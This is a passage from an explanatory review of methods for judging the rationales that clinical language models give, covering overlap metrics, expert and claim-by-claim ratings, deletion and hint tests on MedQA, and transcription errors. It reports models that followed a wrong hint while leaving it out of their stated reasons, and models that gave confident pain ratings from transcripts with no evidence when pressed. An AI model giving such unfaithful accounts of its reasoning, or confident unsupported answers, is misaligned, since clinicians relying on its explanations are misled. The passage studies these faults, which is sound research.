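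The disagreement cannot be due only to the rationale writers knowing the label. The rationales for the dementia study and the machine-written ones for the triage study both came from models that knew the answer, yet Reason2Decide did better than label-only training. Knowing the answer may be harmful mainly when the rationale comes before the label. This also matters for systems such as *ReMedi*, by Cao, Chen and colleagues, which uses the correct outcome to generate new rationales for difficult cases when training a model to predict outcomes from health records.

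A shortage of data is also an unlikely explanation. In the dementia study, rationale-first training fell further behind as the training set grew. The triage method worked both with 12 per cent of the notes and with all of them.

The choice of baseline can determine whether rationales appear to help or hurt. In Su and colleagues' dementia study, rationale-first models had a mean ROC-AUC of about 0.60, compared with about 0.55 for the same models without any training. Those two figures alone would make the rationales look helpful, although the comparison is rough because the scoring and the number of test cases differed.

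None of these studies tested scrambled rationales placed after the label. Scrambling hardly reduced the benefit in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, so the gains on triage notes may not depend on medical reasoning either. None of the studies compared rationale-first with label-first training on doctors' free-text notes. They also did not compare label-only training with rationale-first training on clinical rationales written without knowledge of the outcome. Su and colleagues suggest giving the label more weight in the loss. If a rationale-first model then matched label-only training, the label's small share of the training target would explain much of the gap.

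## How are rationales judged in clinical text?

A clinical expert rated GPT-5.4's dementia rationales highly, but models trained on those rationales predicted dementia less accurately than models trained on labels alone. Expert ratings compare a rationale with the expert's opinion. Other studies compare rationales with a reference text or with the patient's record, and each of these comparisons measures something different.

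| Method | Point of comparison | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | the words of a reference rationale | it uses the same words |
| BERTScore | numerical representations of those words | it uses similar words in similar contexts |
| Clinicians' ratings | the clinician's knowledge, and sometimes the record | it convinces an expert |
| Claim-by-claim checking | the record | the record supports its statements |
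| Scoring by a language model | whatever the prompt specifies | depends on the prompt |

None of these methods examines what made the model choose its label. They can measure plausibility or groundedness, but not faithfulness.

### Similar words, opposite meanings

ROUGE counts the words that a rationale shares with a reference rationale, which is usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Researchers often report each as an F1 score. For single words, this is:

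ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in rationale + words in reference)

Suppose a clinician's reason for labelling the running example NEGATIVE is "The fever has not gone."

| Rationale | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fever has gone." | no | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| "The patient still has a fever." | yes | 0.55 | 0 | 0.36 |

The false rationale scores better on all three measures because it contains all but one of the words in the reference, while the correct rationale shares only "the", "has" and "fever" with it.

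BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less. It compares tokens by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token in its context, so "fever" can partly match "temperature". To get recall, it matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the rationale and averages the similarities. To get precision, it matches each token in the rationale to the reference in the same way, and it then combines the two as F1.

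BERTScore can still miss a reversed negation. In a made-up example, the false rationale "The fever has gone" shares four words with the reference, each with a similarity of 0.95, and the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.60. Recall is then 0.88, precision is 0.95 and the score is 0.91. The correct rationale would have to score above 0.91 to rank above the false one. In practice, "gone" has a somewhat different embedding after "not", which lowers the false rationale's score a little. But "not" is only one token in the average, and its effect shrinks as the rationale gets longer.

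Low scores are hard to interpret too, because two clinicians can give different good reasons for the same label. The same limits apply to the scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for Vietnamese medical conversations.

### Evidence for diagnostic codes

Overlap is easier to interpret for extractive rationales, since the rationale and the reference come from the same record. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) used overlap to study diagnostic coding, in which a classifier assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to a hospital discharge summary. Medical professionals marked 5,391 passages that supported the codes in 150 summaries. The passages included medicines and indirect signs as well as direct mentions of a disease.

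The researchers compared these passages with evidence from several sources. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Source of the evidence | Same passages | Same words in the same places | Same words anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash, a language model | 21.6 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Medical terms already linked to codes | 10.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| The 200 tokens with the most attention in PLM-ICD | 0.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

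PLM-ICD is a classifier that gives each token an attention weight, which determines how much the token contributes to the decision on each code. Its evidence matched the professionals' choices poorly, and was the worst of the three when its position in the summary also had to match. However, the evidence still contained much of the information needed to assign the codes. When Li and colleagues deleted everything except the 200 tokens with the most attention, PLM-ICD's precision fell by only 10 per cent on the 50 most common codes and 25 per cent on the full set.

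The reverse test, deleting the tokens with the most attention, harmed PLM-ICD less than it harmed LAAT, a similar classifier. The researchers think PLM-ICD can find enough information in the rest of the summary. The evidence that its attention weights are faithful is therefore mixed.

The researchers did not run either test on Gemini's passages. They gave Gemini a code and asked it to find support in the record, so its passages do not explain why PLM-ICD, or any other classifier, chose the code. Gemini's higher scores show only that its passages are more like those medical professionals select.

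Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the annotators' conventions. When the researchers added examples from five annotated records to the prompt, Gemini's score for marking the same words in the same places as the annotators rose from 27.0 to 53.8 per cent for high blood pressure. Gemini probably learned which mentions the annotators tended to mark and how many words they included, since it could hardly have learned much medicine from five records.

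More plausible evidence can also come with worse labels. The researchers trained another model on Gemini's passages to find the evidence and assign the codes in one step. Its passages had an F1 of 26.5 per cent against the professionals' passages, compared with 18.2 per cent for Gemini's on the same data. But its macro-F1 for the codes was 53.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for PLM-ICD.

### What medical papers call faithfulness

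Some medical researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a source or a reference answer. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions of the kind patients ask after surgery. One version was unmodified, one had extra training on such questions, one could look up documents about recovery, and one had both the training and the documents.

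The researchers defined faithfulness as alignment with a reference answer. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored it from 1 (minimal alignment) to 5 (complete alignment without contradiction). The average scores were 3.7 for the unmodified version and 4.4 to 4.6 for the others.

These scores do not measure how the model reached its answers. The model did not classify anything, so there was no label for a rationale to explain. Of the terms used for classifiers, groundedness is the closest to what the scores measure, although they compare the answer with a reference rather than with the patient's own text.

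Even as a measure of accuracy, the comparison favours the modified versions. The reference answers came from the same source materials as the training questions and the documents. The modified versions were also instructed to decline questions unrelated to surgery, whereas the unmodified version had no such instructions and answered all 30. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts probably account for the differences in faithfulness.

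They compared the automatic scores with one clinician's using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. It was 0.90 for the unmodified version but 0.73 for the version with both training and documents. They suggest that the automatic judge is less reliable for more complex systems. The correlation may also be lower because most of that version's answers scored close to 5, which makes them hard to rank. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a judge that always scored one point higher than the clinician would still have a correlation of 1.

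Clinicians do not always agree on whether an answer is correct. Three clinicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect without being told which of the four versions had produced it. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 across the versions. The clinicians disagreed about at least one of the four answers for 57 of the 150 questions. If experts disagree this often about whether an answer is correct, one expert's rating of a rationale on a ten-point scale is weak evidence of its quality.

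### Checking one claim at a time

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had people check each statement in a rationale separately, because a rating for the whole rationale can hide a single false statement. Language models estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from transcripts of interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks.

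For 50 transcripts, GPT-5 split the rationales of Llama 3.1 70B into 359 claims, each stating one observation or inference. Three trained students read each claim alongside the transcript and the model's severity score. They answered three questions:

- Do the patient's words support the claim, directly or by reasonable inference?
- Is the model's inference correct?
- If the inference is correct, is the severity too low, too high or appropriate?

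By majority vote, the students found that 88.9 per cent of the claims were stated directly in the transcript and another 6.4 per cent were reasonably implied, so 95.3 per cent had support. They found 3.6 per cent unsupported and reached no majority on the rest. They judged 88.6 per cent of the inferences correct and 11.4 per cent incorrect. With about seven claims per transcript, that is roughly four incorrect inferences for every five patients.

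The students' agreement was much less impressive than these results. Kaliosis and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For categories such as "supported" and "not supported", Dₒ is the share of pairs of ratings for the same claim that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ after shuffling all the ratings among the claims. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

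| Question | Pairs of ratings that agreed (%) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | 94.8 | 0.424 |
| Is the inference correct? | 90.9 | 0.575 |
| Is the severity appropriate? | not reported | 0.038 |

Alpha can be low even when most ratings agree. On the first question, 5.2 per cent of pairs differed, so Dₒ is 0.052. The published figures imply that about 4.7 per cent of all ratings were "not supported". If the ratings were shuffled, about 9 per cent of pairs would differ (2 × 0.047 × 0.953 ≈ 0.09). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.052 / 0.09, or about 0.42. The students mostly agreed because nearly every claim was supported, and they would often have agreed without reading the transcripts.

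The students agreed far less about which claims were faulty. About 33 claims were marked as unsupported by at least one student, but the agreement figures imply that only about 5 were marked by all three. For incorrect inferences, the numbers are about 68 and 19. So 95.3 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how many claims have support, but a single checker would be unreliable at finding the ones that don't.

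Kaliosis and colleagues call the agreement on the first two questions moderate to substantial. On the scale they cite, both values are moderate, and Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. The researchers dropped the severity question because agreement on it was close to chance. Unclear wording may have contributed to the disagreement about inferences. The instructions asked whether the reasoning supported the model's score, while the on-screen question asked whether the inference was accurate.

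The study presents these results under the heading of faithfulness, but the first question measures groundedness and the second measures whether the reasoning is sound. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that they did not study how models arrive at their predictions. Checking claims one by one also cannot reveal omissions. A rationale could leave out a patient's nightmares, even if they had determined the score, and still have every claim marked as supported.

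Well-supported claims do not guarantee a good prediction either. When its prompt included the same background information, Llama's severity estimates correlated with the patients' own scores at only 0.40 to 0.47, depending on the form of the answer.

### Errors between the claims

A rationale's conclusion may not follow from its claims, even when each claim is true. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in computational phenotyping, which sorts patients into medically defined groups using their records. Three models with 14 to 32 billion parameters used lists of intensive care events to assign each patient to one of eight groups, based on the type and order of breathing support. The table applies the study's error categories to the fever sentence.

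| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation correctness | A conclusion contradicts its premise or a known fact | "The fever has not gone, so the patient has recovered." |
| Restoration | The model corrects an error without acknowledging it | It first writes that the fever has gone, then gives the lingering fever as its reason |
| Unfaithful shortcut | The model justifies its answer illogically without admitting it | "The swelling has gone down, so the news is bad." |
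| Few-shot biasing | Examples that all have the same label pull the answer towards that label | Every example in the prompt is NEGATIVE |
| Hint biasing | A suggested answer influences the model, which does not say so | The prompt suggests NEUTRAL |

Reviewers looked for the first three kinds of error by reading the responses, but detecting few-shot and hint biasing requires tests that change the prompt. The researchers' example of an explanation error is the conclusion that a patient received only invasive ventilation because the patient was not intubated, when invasive ventilation requires intubation. The models tended to classify any mention of a ventilator as invasive treatment, which suggests that the prompt should define the treatments more fully.

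All three models made errors, but agreement between the reviewers was generally low, even though they had helped develop the categories. The researchers therefore recorded only whether a response contained an error, not how many. Some disagreement is understandable because the categories overlap. For example, the sentence about swelling is an incorrect explanation, and it is also an unfaithful shortcut if the label is right.

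Checking a rationale for errors can show that it leaves out part of the model's reasoning. If a model writes that the fever has gone and later relies on the fever, the rationale omits whatever caused the change. The reader still can't tell whether the first statement affected the label. One model, Phi-4, made errors in about the same number of responses whether the prompt asked for no reasoning, some or a lot, but it was most accurate when asked for a lot. Pungitore and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors had little effect on its performance. They also say they don't know which of their tests, if any, best reflects the models' internal reasoning.

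### Does a rationale help its reader?

A more practical test is whether rationales help people make better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for law schools. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. They divided the students into four groups of 20 and gave each group different information alongside the answers.

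| Information with the answer | Students' accuracy (%) | Accepted a right answer (%) | Corrected a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| Expert explanations | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points. About 16 points came from students accepting more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. The students who saw these explanations were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5 alone, which got 60 per cent right, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

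The effect is large for groups of this size, but the experiment had no group working without AI, so it does not show how much the students gained from AI overall. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each possible answer, which may have given students arguments for the right answer when ChatGPT-5 chose a wrong one. An ordinary rationale, such as "The patient still has a fever", supports only one label, so it may be less useful for catching errors.

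In one experiment with visual puzzles, explanations made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate. The 27 students had to complete patterns of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the system's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after they saw the system's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

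In a separate experiment with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanations of the puzzles corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent. The differences between groups could be due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems because a reader can compare the argument directly with the question. This is only one possible reason, since the two tasks also used different models and explanations. Like the students with the logic questions, a clinician reading a rationale beside a short note can compare the two, for example by checking whether the note mentions a fever. But a note may not contain enough information to settle a diagnosis, whereas a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. The researchers also caution that experts making real decisions may respond differently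 from students.

Better decisions show that the explanations contained something useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Cohen and colleagues also tested whether students found the correct answer, not whether they could predict ChatGPT-5's answer. The expert explanations came from a preparation guide and earlier researchers, so they could not describe ChatGPT-5's reasons. Students who read them still scored 7 points higher than students who saw only the answers, although the difference could be due to chance.

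Researchers could test whether faithfulness itself helps readers by giving two groups of clinicians the same labels with equally convincing rationales, faithful for the first group and unfaithful for the second. If faithfulness helps, the first group should notice more of the classifier's errors, such as a NEGATIVE label that depends on the word "but".

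## Do medical rationales cite what drives the answer?

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call a rationale unsound if it cites something that had no influence on the answer, and incomplete if it leaves out something that did. Researchers have looked for both faults in medical rationales by adapting the deletion and hint tests first used on ordinary text. Most used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

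### Deleting the findings that a rationale cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to three closed models. Each model answered in up to five steps, and each step had to include a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

They call the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer causal density:

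causal density = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of steps for question i, and cᵢ is the number of removals that change the answer. If one removal out of four changes the answer, the question contributes 0.25. The damage rate is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong, for questions the model first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share that make the answer right, for the other questions.

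| Model | Accuracy, full question (%) | Accuracy after removals (%) | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 78 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 84 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Removing a step left the answer unchanged about nine times in ten, but accuracy fell overall for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues say that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, because the rescue rates are higher than the damage rates. However, the rescue rate is a share of the questions a model first got wrong, while the damage rate is a share of those it got right, and these groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so the removals lost it the equivalent of 4.6 right answers and gained it 2.5.

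The rescue rates are also weak evidence that the rationales were unfaithful, because a model may have been undecided about the questions it got wrong. The published figures imply that removals changed more than half of ChatGPT-5's wrong answers but only 5 per cent of its right ones. Some of those wrong answers might have changed if the researchers had asked the same questions again with nothing removed, but they report no such control.

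### Do accurate and consistent models cite better reasons?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and named the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted the explicit mentions of one concept from the question, asked again, and repeated this for each concept. Their Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is:

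CFS = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

Overall, deletion changed the answer for 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that three common signs of reliability are misleading:

- Accuracy: the average score was 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones.
- Consistency: the more often a model repeated its answer over ten runs, the lower its score (a correlation of −0.466).
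- Agreement: pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2 per cent of the time, but the average overlap between their cited concepts was only 8.8 per cent.

The first two results could arise even if the concepts did not affect the answer, because an unstable answer is likely to change after any deletion. If a model gives its most common answer in a fraction *a* of its runs, two runs on the same question will differ with a probability of at least 1 − *a*. The last column of the table applies this bound to the published consistency figures, assuming that the deletion test used the same degree of randomness as the consistency test.

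| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | CFS | Changes expected with no deletion (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79 | 92 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72 | 83 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82 | 92 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83 | 91 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| MedGemma 27B | 87 | 96 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55 | 73 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On this assumption, instability alone could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but only a small part of MedGemma's. Bolla and colleagues do not report asking the unchanged question again as a control.

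The paper's worked example suggests that the problem is real. The question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.60 because three of its five concepts counted as causal. Two of these were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The case as printed in the paper mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted from it, although one of the possible answers is "low PTH", which means hypoparathyroidism. GPT-4o mini also changed its answer to this question after one of three rewordings meant to keep every clinical detail.

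The low overlap between models is also hard to interpret, because runs of the same model overlapped even less. MiniMax and MedGemma shared 9 per cent of their concepts with each other, but separate runs shared only 6 per cent for MiniMax and 7 per cent for MedGemma. Much of the difference between the models may therefore come from how each one words or selects concepts from one run to the next.

The study shows that an accurate, consistent model can cite concepts that individually make little difference to its answer. MiniMax is the clearest example, with 83 per cent accuracy and a score of 0.13. The study does not establish that accuracy or consistency makes a rationale less faithful.

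### Two symptoms, one label

A more basic objection to both studies is that an answer supported by several findings may stay the same when any one of them is removed, even if the model used them all. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps.

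Suppose a patient says, "I'm afraid I'm calling again. The fever has not gone. The pain is worse." Two classifiers answer NEGATIVE and give the same rationale, "The patient still has a fever and the pain is worse." The first classifier answers NEGATIVE if it detects either symptom, while the second reacts only to the word "afraid".

| Text the classifier receives | Reacts to either symptom | Reacts to "afraid" |
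|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | NEGATIVE | NEGATIVE |
| Without the fever | NEGATIVE | NEGATIVE |
| Without the pain | NEGATIVE | NEGATIVE |
| Without either symptom | NEUTRAL | NEGATIVE |

The first classifier's rationale is faithful and the second's is not, but removing one symptom at a time gives both rationales a score of zero. Removing both symptoms together distinguishes them. Shapley values would also distinguish them, because each symptom would get half of the credit in the first classifier and none in the second.

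Exam questions probably contain much of this redundancy, because their writers include several clues to one diagnosis. One question in Afolabi and colleagues' study describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light-coloured skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing microbes. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Because the finding was still in the question, an unchanged answer does not show whether the model used it.

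Redundancy could also help explain why right answers had lower scores than wrong ones in Bolla and colleagues' study. When all the clues point to the right answer, losing one should matter less than when the model has misread the case and is relying on a single detail.

Both teams acknowledge the problem. Afolabi and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on causal influence, and Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their limitations. Deleting combinations of findings would largely solve it, and five cited findings have only 31 possible combinations, few enough to test on a sample of cases. Until someone does this, readers cannot conclude from a causal density of 0.10 that 90 per cent of the steps were unfaithful.

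### Measuring the effect of a whole concept

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of unstable answers by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They also test for omissions by measuring the effect of every concept in the question, not just those the rationale cites.

GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question with the information about one concept removed. If p(y) is the probability of answer y before the removal and p′(y) is its probability afterwards, the concept's causal effect is:

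CE = Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)], summed over all answers y

Suppose a model chooses A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time, and removing a concept changes these figures to 60 and 40 per cent. With natural logarithms, the causal effect is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. The effect is zero if removing the concept leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The researchers compare this with the share of rationales that present the concept as an influence, again using GPT-4o as the judge. As in the correlational counterfactual test, the faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, here across all the concepts in a question. To get steadier estimates from few questions, they use a statistical model based on the assumption that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

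On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain.

Individual questions are more informative. One describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, insists she is fat and refuses fluids and meals, but is alert and oriented when she reaches hospital. The question is which long-term treatment is best.

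| Concept | Effect on Claude | Cited by Claude (%) | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96 | 0.02 | 44 |

Claude's rationales never mentioned the patient's mental state, which had the largest effect on its answers, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had a small effect. The vital signs might have had a small effect because the question also says that she collapsed, which could make them redundant. Redundancy cannot explain why the rationales left out her mental state, because removing that information from the question changed the answers. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

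McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, applied the same measure to 20 MedQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.169 with 92 per cent accuracy, Llama 3 70B scored 0.217 with 78 per cent, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.286 with 44 per cent. They conclude that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises, but three models with heavily overlapping intervals are too little evidence for that. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell to 0.063 and Llama 3 8B's rose to 0.418, but the intervals were again too wide to show which order is better.

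### Hints and answer positions

Afolabi and colleagues also tested for omissions by adding a sentence such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
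| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

These results are much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the deletion results. The hint changed most of the answers, yet two of the models left it out of their reasons. The researchers searched for set phrases about using or following the hint, so they may have missed subtler mentions, but that is unlikely to explain a rate of zero.

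Claude chose the wrong answer about 80 per cent of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, though a mention would at least have given readers a reason to check the answer.

A third test used three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. When the right answer to the test question was not B, the models chose B no more than 2 per cent of the time. Their rationales never mentioned the position of the answers, but there was no influence to report. Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that a similar pattern could sway older models.

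The researchers also had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors rated medical accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.65 for Claude, while the laypeople found the two about equally trustworthy (3.98 and 3.91). These ratings measure the quality of the answers, not their faithfulness.

Luo and colleagues propose deleting from the prompt whatever a model's first rationale did not credit, then asking the question again, instead of asking the model to admit what else influenced it. On general-knowledge questions with hints, this raised Matton and colleagues' faithfulness measure from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method would be riskier with a patient's notes, because a short rationale may not mention everything needed for the right label.

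### From exam questions to notes

Multiple-choice results carry over only partly to classifying notes. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which a leading model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicted its accuracy on real cases. Nobody has shown that faithfulness carries over any better. MedQA is also public, so a model may have been trained on some of its questions. The model could then recall the answer no matter what text the researchers delete, which would lower its causal density but wouldn't show how it handles an unfamiliar patient.

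The percentages from MedQA are poor estimates for a classifier of clinical notes. Notes often repeat the same finding in several places, so deleting one mention would be an even weaker test than it is on exam questions. Many note classifiers are also trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas these studies used general models with only a prompt.

The hint results are probably the most relevant to clinical practice, because notes often contain a colleague's opinion, such as a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter. A rationale that cited only the symptoms would hide the classifier's reliance on that opinion. The anaesthesia plan posed the same risk in Chen, Ruan and colleagues' study.

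In two studies of other clinical material, researchers removed several pieces of evidence at once. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a system that predicts patients' risk from measurements taken over time and writes a rationale. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements cited in some or all of the rationale's sentences and ran the system again. The more they erased, the further the predictions moved from the originals, and agreement fell below chance when they erased everything cited. Erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference.

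This is better evidence of sound rationales than any of the MedQA results, and it largely avoids the redundancy problem. However, the cited measurements were probably the abnormal ones, which would matter to almost any predictor, so a rationale by a doctor who had never seen the system might pass the same test. Erasing abnormal measurements that the rationale did not cite would be a stricter control.

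*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used long free-text documents, which are closer to clinical notes. Language models read the plan for a clinical trial and predicted, for example, whether the trial would finish or stop early. Shen compared the effect of deleting the passages cited in a rationale with that of deleting the same number of random passages. The models' own rationales did worse on such tests than explanations from a simpler predictor, which adds up weights for named concepts found in the text. The simpler predictor has an advantage by design, because its explanation lists the largest terms in its sum.

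### Pain ratings from sentences about something else

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) used inputs that contained no evidence for an answer, whereas the inputs in all the tests above contained at least some. In the experiment that supplied the recordings, 51 people kept one hand in cold or warm water while reading aloud standard sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." At intervals, they said how much pain they felt. Language models received a transcript of one utterance and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or decline to answer.

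The standard sentences should reveal nothing about pain, mainly because the experiment fixed the words in advance and assigned them in random order. De and Pavuluri also trained two simple classifiers to detect pain and tested them on new speakers. The one that used the sound of the voice had a ROC-AUC of 0.622, and the one that used the words had 0.489, about the same as guessing. The second result alone would not prove that the words were uninformative, since a better classifier might have found something, but together with the random order it is convincing.

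With ordinary prompts, six of the seven models declined to rate at least 99 per cent of these transcripts. When the speaker had said a rating aloud, all seven identified it with at least 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers then put pressure on the models in several ways, such as telling them that a doctor needed a number immediately and that declining was not an option, or having the user suggest a rating of about 8. The table counts a rating as confident if the model reported a confidence of at least 0.7. All figures in the table are percentages.

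| Model | Declined, ordinary prompt | Declined, doctor's demand | Confident rating, doctor's demand | Confident rating, user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 59 | 15 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 37 | 53 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 96 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 15 | 76 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 57 | 1 | 0 |

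GPT-5.2 declined 18 per cent of the time with one wording of the doctor's demand and 100 per cent with another. When it gave a number, it usually reported low confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident ratings under all three wordings.

The models had to quote the part of the transcript that supported the pain rating, rather than write a free-text rationale. De and Pavuluri do not report how often the models gave a quotation or what they quoted. None of the words were related to the speaker's pain, so any quotation would be an invented reason, and a checker could reject it without knowing the true pain level.

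A rationale can be faithful to the model even if the reason it gives is medically invalid. A model gave a transcript that read "10 inches" a pain rating of 10 with a confidence of 1.0, apparently because of the number. The rationale "The speaker said 10" would quote the transcript correctly and might well identify what produced the rating, but it would not be evidence that the speaker was in pain.

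## What do transcription errors do to labels and rationales?

When patients speak instead of writing, a classifier usually works from a transcript. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the recording into text, and a language model turns the text into a label and a rationale:

recording a → transcript w → label y and rationale r

The recogniser picks the word sequence w that is most probable given the recording a. The language model then produces the label y and rationale r from w alone, without the recording or the other word sequences the recogniser considered. If a word is missing from the transcript, the model can only guess it from the words around it.

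### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares an automatic transcript with one made by a person. A program lines up the two texts so that as few words as possible differ. It then counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides the total by N, the number of words in the human transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A perfect transcript has a word error rate of zero. The rate can exceed 100 per cent, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. *Beyond WER* (2026) calculates the rate for a set of recordings by dividing their total errors by their total words, so long conversations count for more than short ones.

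*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that the formula gives every error the same weight. Two faulty transcripts of the 11-word sentence "The swelling has gone down but the fever has not gone" show why this is a problem.

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The swelling has gone down but the fever has gone" | 1 deletion | 9% | reversed for the fever |
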